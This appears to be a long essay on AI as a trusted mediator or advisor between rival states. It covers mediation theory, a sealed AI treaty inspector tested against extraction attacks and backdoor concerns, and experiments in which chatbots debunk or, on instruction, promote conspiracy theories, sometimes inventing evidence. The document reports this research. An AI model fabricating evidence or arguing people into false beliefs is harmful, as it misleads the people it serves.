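When two sides cannot agree because they lack information about each other, a third party might tell each side what its rival cannot credibly say. To do this, the mediator needs its own source of information, such as an intelligence service. Otherwise, as Kydd (2003) points out in *Which Side Are You On?*, the sides can still bluff. If side A trusts the mediator and the mediator trusts side B, then B has as much reason to exaggerate to the mediator as it had to exaggerate to A.

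A third party also has to be credible. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks, and the Russians told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's proposals. Kydd attributes the difference to Haig's sympathy for Britain and Russia's sympathy for Serbia.

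Kydd argues, more surprisingly, that a neutral mediator can be as hard to believe as a hostile one. Suppose A is choosing between demanding 70 and demanding 90, and asks a mediator whether B is resolute. If the mediator says yes, A demands 70 and B accepts. If the mediator says no, A demands 90 and there may be a war. A mediator who cares only about peace will always say yes, so A learns nothing. A mediator who also wants A to do well would like A to get 90 when that is safe, so this mediator's warning is credible. The sympathy can't be too strong, though, because a mediator who cared more about A's gains than A does would hide real dangers.

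Kydd cites some historical support. Regan found that neutral interventions went with longer conflicts than biased ones did, and Gelpi found that the challenger in a crisis did worse when it was an ally of the mediator. These are correlations, and third parties choose which conflicts to enter. Building trust between enemies seems to call for a different kind of mediator. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd finds that in a single encounter, mediators who favour one side or want only cooperation are ineffective at building trust. A mediator who cares about the issue and holds a moderate position on it can succeed, and a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference.

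An AI advisor's credibility depends heavily on what its makers reward in training. If they train it to reduce conflict, governments will have the same reason to doubt it as Kydd's neutral mediator. If they reward it only for accuracy, it has no such incentive to exaggerate, but governments need some way to confirm how it was trained. Shulman's suggestion that each camp build its own model offers another solution, since each government would hear unwelcome news from a system on its own side.

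A mediator with no information of its own can still help if it keeps secrets. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, analyse a mediator that hears each side in private and then proposes a split, which either side may refuse. Suppose two states dispute 100 and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each state has a two in three chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only the state itself knows which. If two states of the same type fight, each gets 40, but a strong state that fights a weak one takes all 80. On average a strong state expects about 53 from war, so it will refuse an even split unless it learns more about its opponent. A weak state would like to appear strong. With these numbers, the following plan prevents the most wars.

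| What the states report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 80–20 five times in six, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 one time in four, and otherwise withdraws, so that war follows |

The withdrawals discourage weak states from claiming to be strong, because a weak state that lies may end up in a war with a strong one and get nothing. The occasional even split between unequal states keeps a strong state from knowing that its opponent is weak. A strong state offered 50 has a three in four chance of facing another strong state. War is then worth ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 80 = 50, so the state has no reason to refuse. Under this plan war breaks out in a third of cases, compared with 40 percent under the best honest arrangement in which the states declare their strength to each other directly. Hörner and colleagues prove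 that their mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement.

The plan works only if the mediator will walk away from two strong states that would have accepted an even split. Kydd objects that such a mediator is "really an automaton", and that a real one who wanted peace would not walk away. A computer program could do so, but Hörner and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in private mediation when the secret is how much a state would suffer in a war rather than how likely it is to win.

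*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the idea with a computer as the mediator. Pairs of participants negotiated over a resource, either by sending messages to each other or by reporting to the computer, which followed a rule they knew exactly. People were more willing to admit weakness to the computer, but they did not reach peaceful settlements more often.

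The reason may be that, with the numbers above, a strong state offered 50 does equally well by accepting or fighting. If even a few weak states have lied, its opponent is a little more likely to be weak than the plan assumes, and fighting becomes the better choice. Participants refused offers less often than this reasoning predicts, but often enough to cancel the benefit of the extra honesty. The computer in this experiment only followed a rule and could not investigate anything, but the result is still a reason not to assume that an impartial machine will bring peace because people confide in it.

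### An AI inspector that keeps secrets

In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only in how many on-site inspections each country would accept a year (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy, and the treaty the two governments signed that summer left out underground tests. An inspector that could see everything and report only one agreed fact would have made a comprehensive ban easier to agree on.

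*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such an inspector from an AI model. The model would run in a "trusted capable model environment", a sealed system where it reads private data and releases only an answer in a form the parties have fixed in advance. Cryptographers can already compute a joint result from secret inputs with mathematical guarantees, but only if they can write the question as an exact formula, such as which of two secret numbers is larger. Their methods are not practical for determining whether a pile of documents describes a banned project. A language model can read the documents, but the assurance that it reads them correctly and keeps them secret is weaker than a proof.

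One of the examples that Shumailov and colleagues give is a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores customer data unsafely, while the business wants to protect its trade secrets. A limit on AI training poses a similar problem. Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Each wants evidence that the other is complying, and neither wants to reveal its training methods. An inspection might go like this:

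1. The states agree on the question, such as "Do these records show a training run above the limit?", and on what counts as a single run.
2. They choose a model whose weights both can examine, and they test it on invented records of permitted and forbidden runs.
3. They fix the prompt, the types of record that the model will read, such as chip inventories, electricity use and computing logs, and the only possible outputs, YES and NO.
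4. They install the system on hardware that both have checked, with no other connection to the outside.
5. The inspected state supplies its records in encrypted form, and the machine decrypts them internally.
6. The model answers, a separate filter blocks everything except the permitted words, and both states receive the same signed answer.
7. The machine erases its memory, so that nothing carries over to the next inspection.

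If each state can see that the other has received the signed answer, the answer becomes common knowledge.

The inspected state has to be sure that nothing but the answer gets out, and its rival has to be sure that the agreed model produced that answer from the agreed records. Some modern processors help with both because they contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides code and data from the rest of the computer and can sign a statement of what it is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working prototype that uses one. The prototype signs digital fingerprints of the model, input and output, so anyone holding the agreed versions can compare them. Fingerprinting a model with seven to nine billion parameters took about a minute, and the signatures added less than 0.2 percent to the running time.

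Duddu and He also attacked the prototype with queries designed to extract protected details. Without defences, two of the three models they tried revealed the details almost every time. They then trained the models to resist such queries and added another model to check and rewrite the answers, and leaks fell to between 0 and 5 percent. The tests used general-knowledge passages, so they show little about how such a system would handle treaty records.

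A 5 percent leak would be far too high for military secrets, but these models could write freely. A system that can answer only YES or NO releases at most one bit of information per question. Twenty well-chosen questions could still pick out one possibility in a million, so a treaty would also have to limit the number of questions.

The hardware is harder to agree on. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and give Intel and Nvidia as examples. Both are American, so China would have to trust its rival's industry. Duddu and He also leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Shumailov and colleagues describe a more thorough solution, so far only a thought experiment, in which the parties build the model into a dedicated chip, compare X-ray images of it with the blueprints and run it inside a cage that blocks radio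 signals.

Even with perfect hardware, both states would need the model's weights to check it for a hidden backdoor. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that publishing the weights lets an adversary search in private for inputs that fool the model. A cheating state could keep altering its records and testing them until the model answered NO. This worry remains, while doubts about the models' ability have faded. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, was right only 35 percent of the time when Shumailov and colleagues asked it to check solutions to a colouring puzzle, but models have improved greatly since then.

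The biggest gap is that the records a state submits may be false or incomplete. A signed fingerprint of the records proves only that nobody swapped them after the state handed them over. A state could train its banned model at a secret site and submit honest records from every other site, and the system would correctly answer NO. Someone would still have to find the secret site, perhaps from satellite images or records of chip sales.

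The same approach could in principle have helped Russia and Japan in 1904. Each would have submitted its war plans, and the machine would have released only a rounded estimate of Japan's chances. Japan could then have shown its strength without revealing how it meant to attack. But Japan could also have submitted plans that exaggerated its strength, and even an accurate estimate would have given Russia reason to send reinforcements.

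### AI in diplomacy so far

No publicly known agreement between states has yet relied on an AI system's finding. Diplomats do use AI, but the uses they describe serve their own side. *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах*, published by the Russian news site АПН in November 2026, quotes Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of the Russian president, on preparing for talks. He said that a user can ask AI to draft a diplomatic agreement and then ask how to make the draft reflect Russia's position more fully. The site could not tell whether he meant a Russian system, because he had recently described discussing Russia with Grok. If envoys on both sides of a negotiation used Grok in this way, it would not be acting as a shared advisor, since each side would be asking it to argue a different case.

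Professional interest in AI is growing. In October 2026 the AI Negotiation Forum, which brings together practitioners and researchers, began a global survey on how AI is changing the way negotiators, mediators and diplomats work. AI has also become a topic in arms control, and the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) assesses its place in the latest review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither the survey nor the paper tests AI as a referee between states.

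The nearest thing to a field test involved private citizens. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process run with the Alliance for Middle East Peace from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, including Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel and Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank. The organisers combined online group dialogues with LLMs and bridging-based ranking, which favours statements that win support across opposing groups over those popular with only one. The participants produced a set of joint statements, including demands to world leaders, and at least 84 percent of those on each side agreed with them.

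That is a striking level of agreement for the time and place, but the participants already worked for peace, and none of them was negotiating for a government. Konya and colleagues' case study has no comparison group, so nobody can say how much the AI added to what human organisers would have achieved without it. Like the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for divided groups, the process was a form of mediation. It helped people find demands they could make together, without requiring them to accept an AI's verdict on the facts of the war.

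## Experiments in which AI corrects false beliefs

An AI advisor is much easier to test on individuals than on governments, and thousands of people have argued with one in controlled experiments. Most of these experiments concern conspiracy theories, which explain public events as the secret work of powerful people. Such beliefs are a demanding test because, according to influential psychological theories, they satisfy emotional needs and so resist evidence.

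Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, considered another explanation, that earlier corrections may have failed because they did not answer each believer's own reasons. Those reasons vary widely. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, later collected the arguments of 112 Americans who discussed the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white Christians. Of the claims they collected, 60 percent were each made by only one person. A chatbot can respond to whichever claims a user raises, whereas a leaflet could not answer them all.

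Each participant in the 2024 study described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI condensed the description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants were then randomly assigned to a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which either argued against the belief for three rounds or, in the control group, discussed an unrelated subject. Afterwards they rated the same statement again.

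Costello and colleagues also put the chatbot on a public website, DebunkBot. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) reproduces the system prompt, which gave the model the user's belief, rating and reasons and told it to "very effectively persuade" the user to drop the belief. Most of the model's messages ran to more than 400 words and most of the users' replies to fewer than 50, so the exchanges resembled a series of short essays more than a dialogue.

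Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, deposited in 2026, include 2,044 believers who rated their theory both before and after the conversation. Debunking lowered belief by about 20 percent. Someone who started at 80 would end at about 64, still thinking the theory more likely true than false. The effect appeared across a wide range of theories, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and it remained two months later.

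Participants also rated popular conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. Their belief in these fell too, and some became less willing to act on such theories. This makes sense if the beliefs share a premise, such as that officials routinely hide the truth. Someone who decides that one cover-up never happened has a little less reason to believe in others.

### The correction of the 2024 study

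In 2026 *Science*, the journal that had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while the editors look into them. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The paper's rules for including participants did not match those in the analysis code, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. These faults made some of the published numbers hard to reproduce. Costello, Pennycook and Rand went back to the raw data and told *Science* that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

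In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello said that none of the conclusions would change. Costello and colleagues deposited the corrected data in late September 2026. After screening, the first experiment has 748 people and the second has 1,346. *Science* does not appear to have published a final notice.

The faults concerned which people to count, and the estimate was still about 20 percent after the recount. The authors did the recount themselves, but they have also released their code and reconstruction files, so other researchers can now check it.

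The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College. He gave no effect sizes, so the replications are better evidence that the effect is real than that it is as large as 20 percent.

### Harder cases

Many popular conspiracy theories are decades old, and a model's training data is full of rebuttals to them. Members of the same research group have since tried the method on beliefs that seemed harder to change. Rabb and colleagues chose antisemitic theories, which draw on centuries of prejudice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested theories about two shootings so recent that nobody had yet written a thorough rebuttal. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues) involved Republicans who believed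 that fraud had tainted the 2020 US presidential election.

| False belief | Participants | Model | Fall in belief relative to an unrelated conversation (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antisemitic conspiracy theory | 1,224 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 points |
| A conspiracy behind the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025 | 1,042 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 points |
| A conspiracy behind the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 | 472 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 points |
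| Fraud changed the result of the 2020 election (second experiment) | 598 | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6 points |

Belief in the antisemitic theories changed the most. Rabb and colleagues contacted the participants again after about five weeks, and 896 returned. In the debunking group, average belief had fallen from 82 before the conversation to 67 just after it, and was 70 at the follow-up. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49 percent of the original change remained. This is less than the four fifths suggested by the debunking group's averages alone, because belief had also fallen in the control group.

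The conversations did not improve attitudes to Jews on average, but among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. This is one of the few signs that correcting a belief can also reduce hostility towards a group, but it is fragile, because a direct comparison of the groups at the follow-up found no significant difference in attitudes. The debunking also worked less well on people who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories.

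The two shootings tested what an AI can do with little information. In the days after the attack on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The model relied less on facts than it did in conversations about older theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. More was known after Kirk's death, and the model's arguments were much like those it used against older theories. In both cases, the conversations averaged about seven minutes and reduced belief by about 7 points.

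The model also made mistakes about a fast-moving event, telling people in 34 of the Kirk conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. Costello, Rabb and colleagues kept these conversations in their main analysis, and removing them made little difference to the immediate results. But such a mistake about the central fact could do lasting damage to the reputation of an advisor that people consult in a crisis.

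The follow-ups to these two experiments measured beliefs about other events, so they do not show how long the original change lasted. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman. Among returning participants, those who had had the debunking conversation had about half the comparison groups' odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever learn the truth about the second attempt. But in the Kirk experiment, the debunking group was just as likely as the comparison groups a month later to suspect a conspiracy behind a shooting at a church in Michigan. The debunking group scored 3.3 points lower on belief in popular conspiracy theories, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had come back.

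Election denial changed least. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans, run before the 2024 election. In the second, final belief that fraud had changed the 2020 result was about 80 on the study's scale in the control group and about 76 in the group that received tailored facts. Hopkins and colleagues found no reliable effect on whether people expected a fair count in 2024 or on how much they disliked the other party. Their abstract reports that the firmest deniers changed their views most, but in most of their supplementary analyses, the strength of people's initial belief made no difference.

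A student thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found no effect. Only 15 people took part in its debunking conversation, far too few to detect a 4-point shift reliably, so the small effects in the larger experiments are more informative. Of all these topics, the 2020 election most resembles the disputes a shared advisor would have to settle, because one political party had a direct stake in the answer.

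### Does the evidence do the work?

People in these experiments do not seem to have simply deferred to the AI. If they had, a clear statement from it that a theory was false should have been enough to move them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 participants. In one, they told participants that the AI wanted to change their minds. In others, they asked participants to debate it, made its answers concise, or had it offer factual information without trying to persuade. The effect persisted in all of these versions and disappeared only when they instructed the AI to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

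The same study found that only the AI's reasoning-based tactics were significantly associated with changes in belief. Participants who said that the AI had persuaded them overwhelmingly credited its rational, evidence-based approach. People tend to describe themselves as rational, so their explanations are less convincing than the results from the version of the experiment without evidence. Friendliness seems to matter little. Rand told Nieman Lab that the AI worked equally well when the researchers had it stop building rapport and just present the facts, but guessed that outright rudeness would have made it less effective.

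Two other experiments included a bare denial, with less clear results. Rabb and colleagues told one group that their belief was a dangerous antisemitic conspiracy theory and gave no arguments. Belief fell by about 4 points relative to the control group, compared with 13 for the full conversation. Hopkins and colleagues had an AI contradict election deniers without using facts or reasoning. People remained exactly as sure of the specific claims they had written down, whereas tailored facts lowered their certainty by about 4 points. The broader belief that fraud had changed the election result fell by 2.3 points after the bare contradiction and by 3.6 points after the facts, but the 2.3-point drop was not clearly different from zero or from the 3.6-point drop. A denial may therefore have some effect on a general opinion even when it doesn't change how sure people are of the supporting claims.

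In the experiments on the two shootings, Costello, Rabb and colleagues gave another group a list of 15 checked facts with references to mainstream news organisations. The list lowered belief in the participants' own theories by only about 1 point more than the unrelated conversation did, while the dialogue lowered it by about 7. The dialogue was tailored to each participant, but it also differed from the list in length and form, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Still, the result fits the original idea that people need an answer to their own reasons.

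Research on other methods has produced similar findings. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* (Stasielowicz, 2026) pooled 273 results from nearly 28,000 people. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, corrections worked better when they examined specific details, such as dates and numbers, than when they encouraged general scepticism. They also worked better when they offered another explanation of the event. The conversations about the Trump shooting are a partial exception, because the AI had some success despite having few details to offer. Believers also had little evidence for their theories at that stage, so pointing this out may have been enough.

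Even an argument from evidence depends on some trust. Suppose a model tells an election denier that a recount by hand matched the machine count. The denier can see why this would matter, but has to take the model's word that the recount took place, since few people will check during a conversation of a few minutes. So these participants did not defer to the AI's conclusion, but many of them probably deferred to it on the facts behind that conclusion. This would also explain why Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, that a model can raise belief in conspiracy theories when researchers instruct it to argue for them.

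### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

Another way to separate authority from evidence is to keep the messages the same and change what people believe about their source. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that they would talk to an AI and others that they would talk to an expert, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. The 955 people in the final sample discussed either a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

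Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between people told they were talking to an AI and people told they were talking to an expert. Having the model write in a more human style made no difference either. In the "expert" group, 45 percent of people later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21 percent suspected an AI. The result stayed the same when Boissin and colleagues excluded people who had not believed the "expert" label. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5 percent against 42.7), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds.

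This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on special trust in AI. It is weaker evidence against deference in general, because an expert is also an authority, and people might have deferred to the expert and the AI about equally.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used human labels that carry much less authority. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, and each named a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. A control group talked to the AI about the fire service. The others debated their theory with Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers described as either an AI or a human. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, with a backstory, typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes.

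Compared with the control group, belief fell by about 8 points under the AI label and 14 under the human labels, all three of which worked about equally well. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and less of a threat to their freedom to decide, and the difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the gap between the AI and human labels.

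These people seem to have had an advantage because they looked like they had no stake in the answer. Expertise can hardly explain it, since none of them would have any special knowledge of a virus. However, the gap between the labels may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and the rest may have been more trusting in general. The researchers also had the AI write in a human tone under both labels, which may have put off people who expected a machine.

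The two experiments conflict on whether a human label helps, and nobody yet knows why. Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons, that people are more wary of AI on questions about their own health and that the public has become more suspicious of chatbots since the earlier study. If the second is right, an AI advisor could become less persuasive over time even as its arguments improve.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether an AI persuades people less when they have been warned that it is politically biased. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control brings the benefits its supporters expect or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before talking with GPT-4.1, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed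 towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when participants received no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, when they received the strongest warning. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken view, the warning reduced the share who abandoned it completely from 34 to 22 percent. Warned participants stayed engaged in the conversation, writing and arguing more than those who received no warning.

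The 28 percent figure measures the effect of lowering trust with one short message, not of removing it altogether. Every group discussed its mistaken view with the AI, so some of the fall in belief may be the usual drift of strong answers towards the middle of a scale rather than persuasion. If so, the warning removed more than 28 percent of the real effect. Even so, most of the persuasion remained among people who had just read that the AI favoured their opponents.

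These experiments suggest that AI corrects false beliefs more by presenting evidence than by getting people to defer to its verdict, and that trust in the source makes a moderate difference. This is encouraging for a shared advisor in one respect, because it could influence rival camps without their first accepting it as an authority, as long as they were willing to argue with it and believed that it reported facts honestly. Partisan attacks would reduce its influence but not eliminate it.

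The same finding limits what an advisor could do. If people change their minds only when the AI answers their own reasons, a government could not settle a dispute by publishing the AI's conclusion. Millions of people would have to talk with the AI privately, and those conversations would not by themselves create common knowledge. Deferring to the AI would be faster, and it may be the only option for questions where laypeople cannot follow the evidence, such as how likely an intelligence explosion is to end in catastrophe. But these experiments give little reason to expect people to accept the AI's conclusion alone on such a question.

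### From paid volunteers to willing users

Participants in these experiments had agreed to join a study, usually for pay, and had not sought correction. This makes the effect of a conversation easier to measure but provides little evidence about who would start one. Boissin and colleagues recruited 8,274 people, and 1,997 finished the study. Outside an experiment, doubters aren't paid to stay in the conversation, and anyone who dislikes the answer can close the window or try another chatbot.

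More than 30,000 people chose to visit the DebunkBot website in its first few months, but the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. Among those who finished and shared their data, Dollman found that 61 percent became less certain of their conspiracy theory, 23 percent did not change and 17 percent became more certain. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much the conversation itself contributed to these results. The visitors were also far from typical believers. Sixty-eight percent of those who gave a political affiliation leaned Democratic, more had a doctorate than had stopped at high school, and some came to test the bot or make fun of it.

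All the experiments measured belief by asking people about it, so participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Rabb and colleagues told one group that its belief was dangerous but gave no arguments. That group could have guessed what the researchers wanted just as easily, yet its ratings moved much less. Effects that last for weeks are also hard to explain as politeness. But a lower rating does not guarantee different behaviour. The researchers did not check, for example, whether participants with doubts about vaccines later got vaccinated.

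The AI's task also differed from a shared advisor's. In nearly every experiment, the researchers chose the right answer beforehand and had the AI argue for it. An advisor would first have to work out the answer, and its users would not know in advance which side it would take. In one version of the debunking conversation in *Just the facts*, the AI offered information without trying to persuade. This was closer to an advisor's task, and it worked, but it still concerned theories with strong evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues note that some unfolding events really will involve a conspiracy and hope that debunking would fail in those cases, but no experiment here tested whether it would.

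Most of the studies also changed beliefs on only one side. If Republicans become less sure that fraud decided an election, they move closer to Democrats, but nobody asked Democrats to give up a mistaken belief of their own. DiGiuseppe and Robison's conversations about economics came closest to testing convergence, because supporters of both parties held mistaken views and both moved towards the economists' views. The topics ranged from rent control to tax cuts, and in each conversation the AI was correcting one person in private. Nobody brought two opponents to the same AI with the same question and measured how far apart their views were afterwards.

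## Experiments in which AI misleads, errs or takes a side

Belief may have fallen in the debunking experiments because people recognised a good argument, or only because they move towards whatever a fluent machine argues for. To find out which, researchers have to let the AI argue for something false.

In their 2026 study of AI that promotes conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues ran four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on the same 100-point scale as before. An automated fact-check classed 91 percent of these theories as false. A model then argued against the theory or for it, which the researchers call "bunking", and participants rated the theory again.

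The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the researchers allowed it to make up evidence. Average belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. Restoring the safeguards in the second experiment changed little. The standard version of GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97 percent of the conversations in which it was told to, and belief rose by 11.9 points.

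Participants also liked the misleading AI better. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking AI's, and found it less adversarial and no more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups of the first experiment, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking. The difference between the groups was small, and in the second experiment it narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, these results don't suggest that an AI loses people's trust by misleading them. Costello and colleagues' explanation is that participants had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking AI challenged their judgement and the bunking AI confirmed it.

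### Where the truth had an advantage

Debunking produced more very large changes in belief than bunking. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side when it argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one. Bunking mostly convinced people that a theory might be partly true, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon one almost entirely.

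The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. The researchers told everyone in the bunking group that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI then rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. However, conditions for a correction were nearly ideal, because it came within minutes and the second AI had a transcript of everything the first had written. The researchers were ethically obliged to correct everyone they had misled, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

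In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points, and raised the proportion who would share one against it by 22 points. Bunking increased supportive posts by 9 points at most, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Perhaps people worry about their reputations when they share something that may be false. If real posts follow the same pattern, people's public posts will lean further towards the truth than their private beliefs.

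The third experiment tested a simple safeguard, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15 percent of bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and it often argued against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was about two thirds as persuasive as it had been without the instruction.

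| Model | Fall in belief after debunking | Rise in belief after bunking | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 points | 13.6 points | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 points | 11.9 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 11.0 points | 4.6 points | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 points | 23.2 points | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 points | 16.1 points | 89% |
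| Grok 4 | 18.5 points | 20.9 points | 82% |

The last three models come from the fourth experiment, in which the researchers again allowed the AI to invent evidence. Making more false claims did not make a model more persuasive. Gemini had the highest proportion of false claims and raised belief the least of the three.

A fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the researchers' instruction to promote the theory. It did so in only 21 percent of its bunking conversations, argued against the theory in 62 percent and refused outright in 16 percent. On average, belief fell by 14 points. So a capable model can resist instructions to mislead people, but since the other three did not, Costello and colleagues conclude that developers have to deliberately build in this resistance.

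Even an accurate model can mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, bunking still raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. A model can leave out context or arrange true facts so that they suggest a false conclusion. A fact-checker would find few errors in the individual claims of such an argument, so anyone testing a shared advisor would also have to judge its conclusions.

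### Fact-checkers with a political slant

A shared advisor would mostly answer questions, not campaign for a position. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) came closer to this with two chatbots that fact-checked political headlines. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and could search the web. One searched left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and answered from a left-wing viewpoint, while the other searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and answered from a right-wing one.

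The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each headline, and rated it again. In the first experiment, everyone used both chatbots. In the second, participants chose one.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
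| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A chatbot from the other political camp changed people's trust in headlines almost as much as one from their own. The exception was true headlines that favoured the other party. Trust in these rose less when a chatbot that seemed to belong to that party confirmed them than when a more moderate one did. This is reasonable, because a slanted source is more likely to confirm news that suits it, whether or not the news is true, so its confirmation is weaker evidence.

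Chatbots' wrong verdicts also changed people's trust in headlines. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by at least as much as when it correctly rejected a false one. People resisted somewhat more when a chatbot endorsed a false headline, but their trust still rose. Even a verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, although it gave people very little information about whether the headline was true. The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain than the others, because the chatbots made few mistakes and probably made them on headlines that were hard to judge.

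The chatbots labelled between 80 and 91 percent of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and the type of headline. This was partly because both were told to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. They differed in tone and sources but mostly agreed on the facts, which is encouraging for Shulman's proposal that each camp build its own AI and compare answers. But the result is a poor guide to what would happen if the two systems regularly contradicted each other.

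Given a choice, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Before using the chatbots, the two groups trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. Afterwards, conservatives trusted those headlines less than liberals did. Correct verdicts had moved both groups in the right direction, so the gap, though small, shows that people can become better informed and further apart at the same time. He and colleagues suspect that conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites partly explains such differences.

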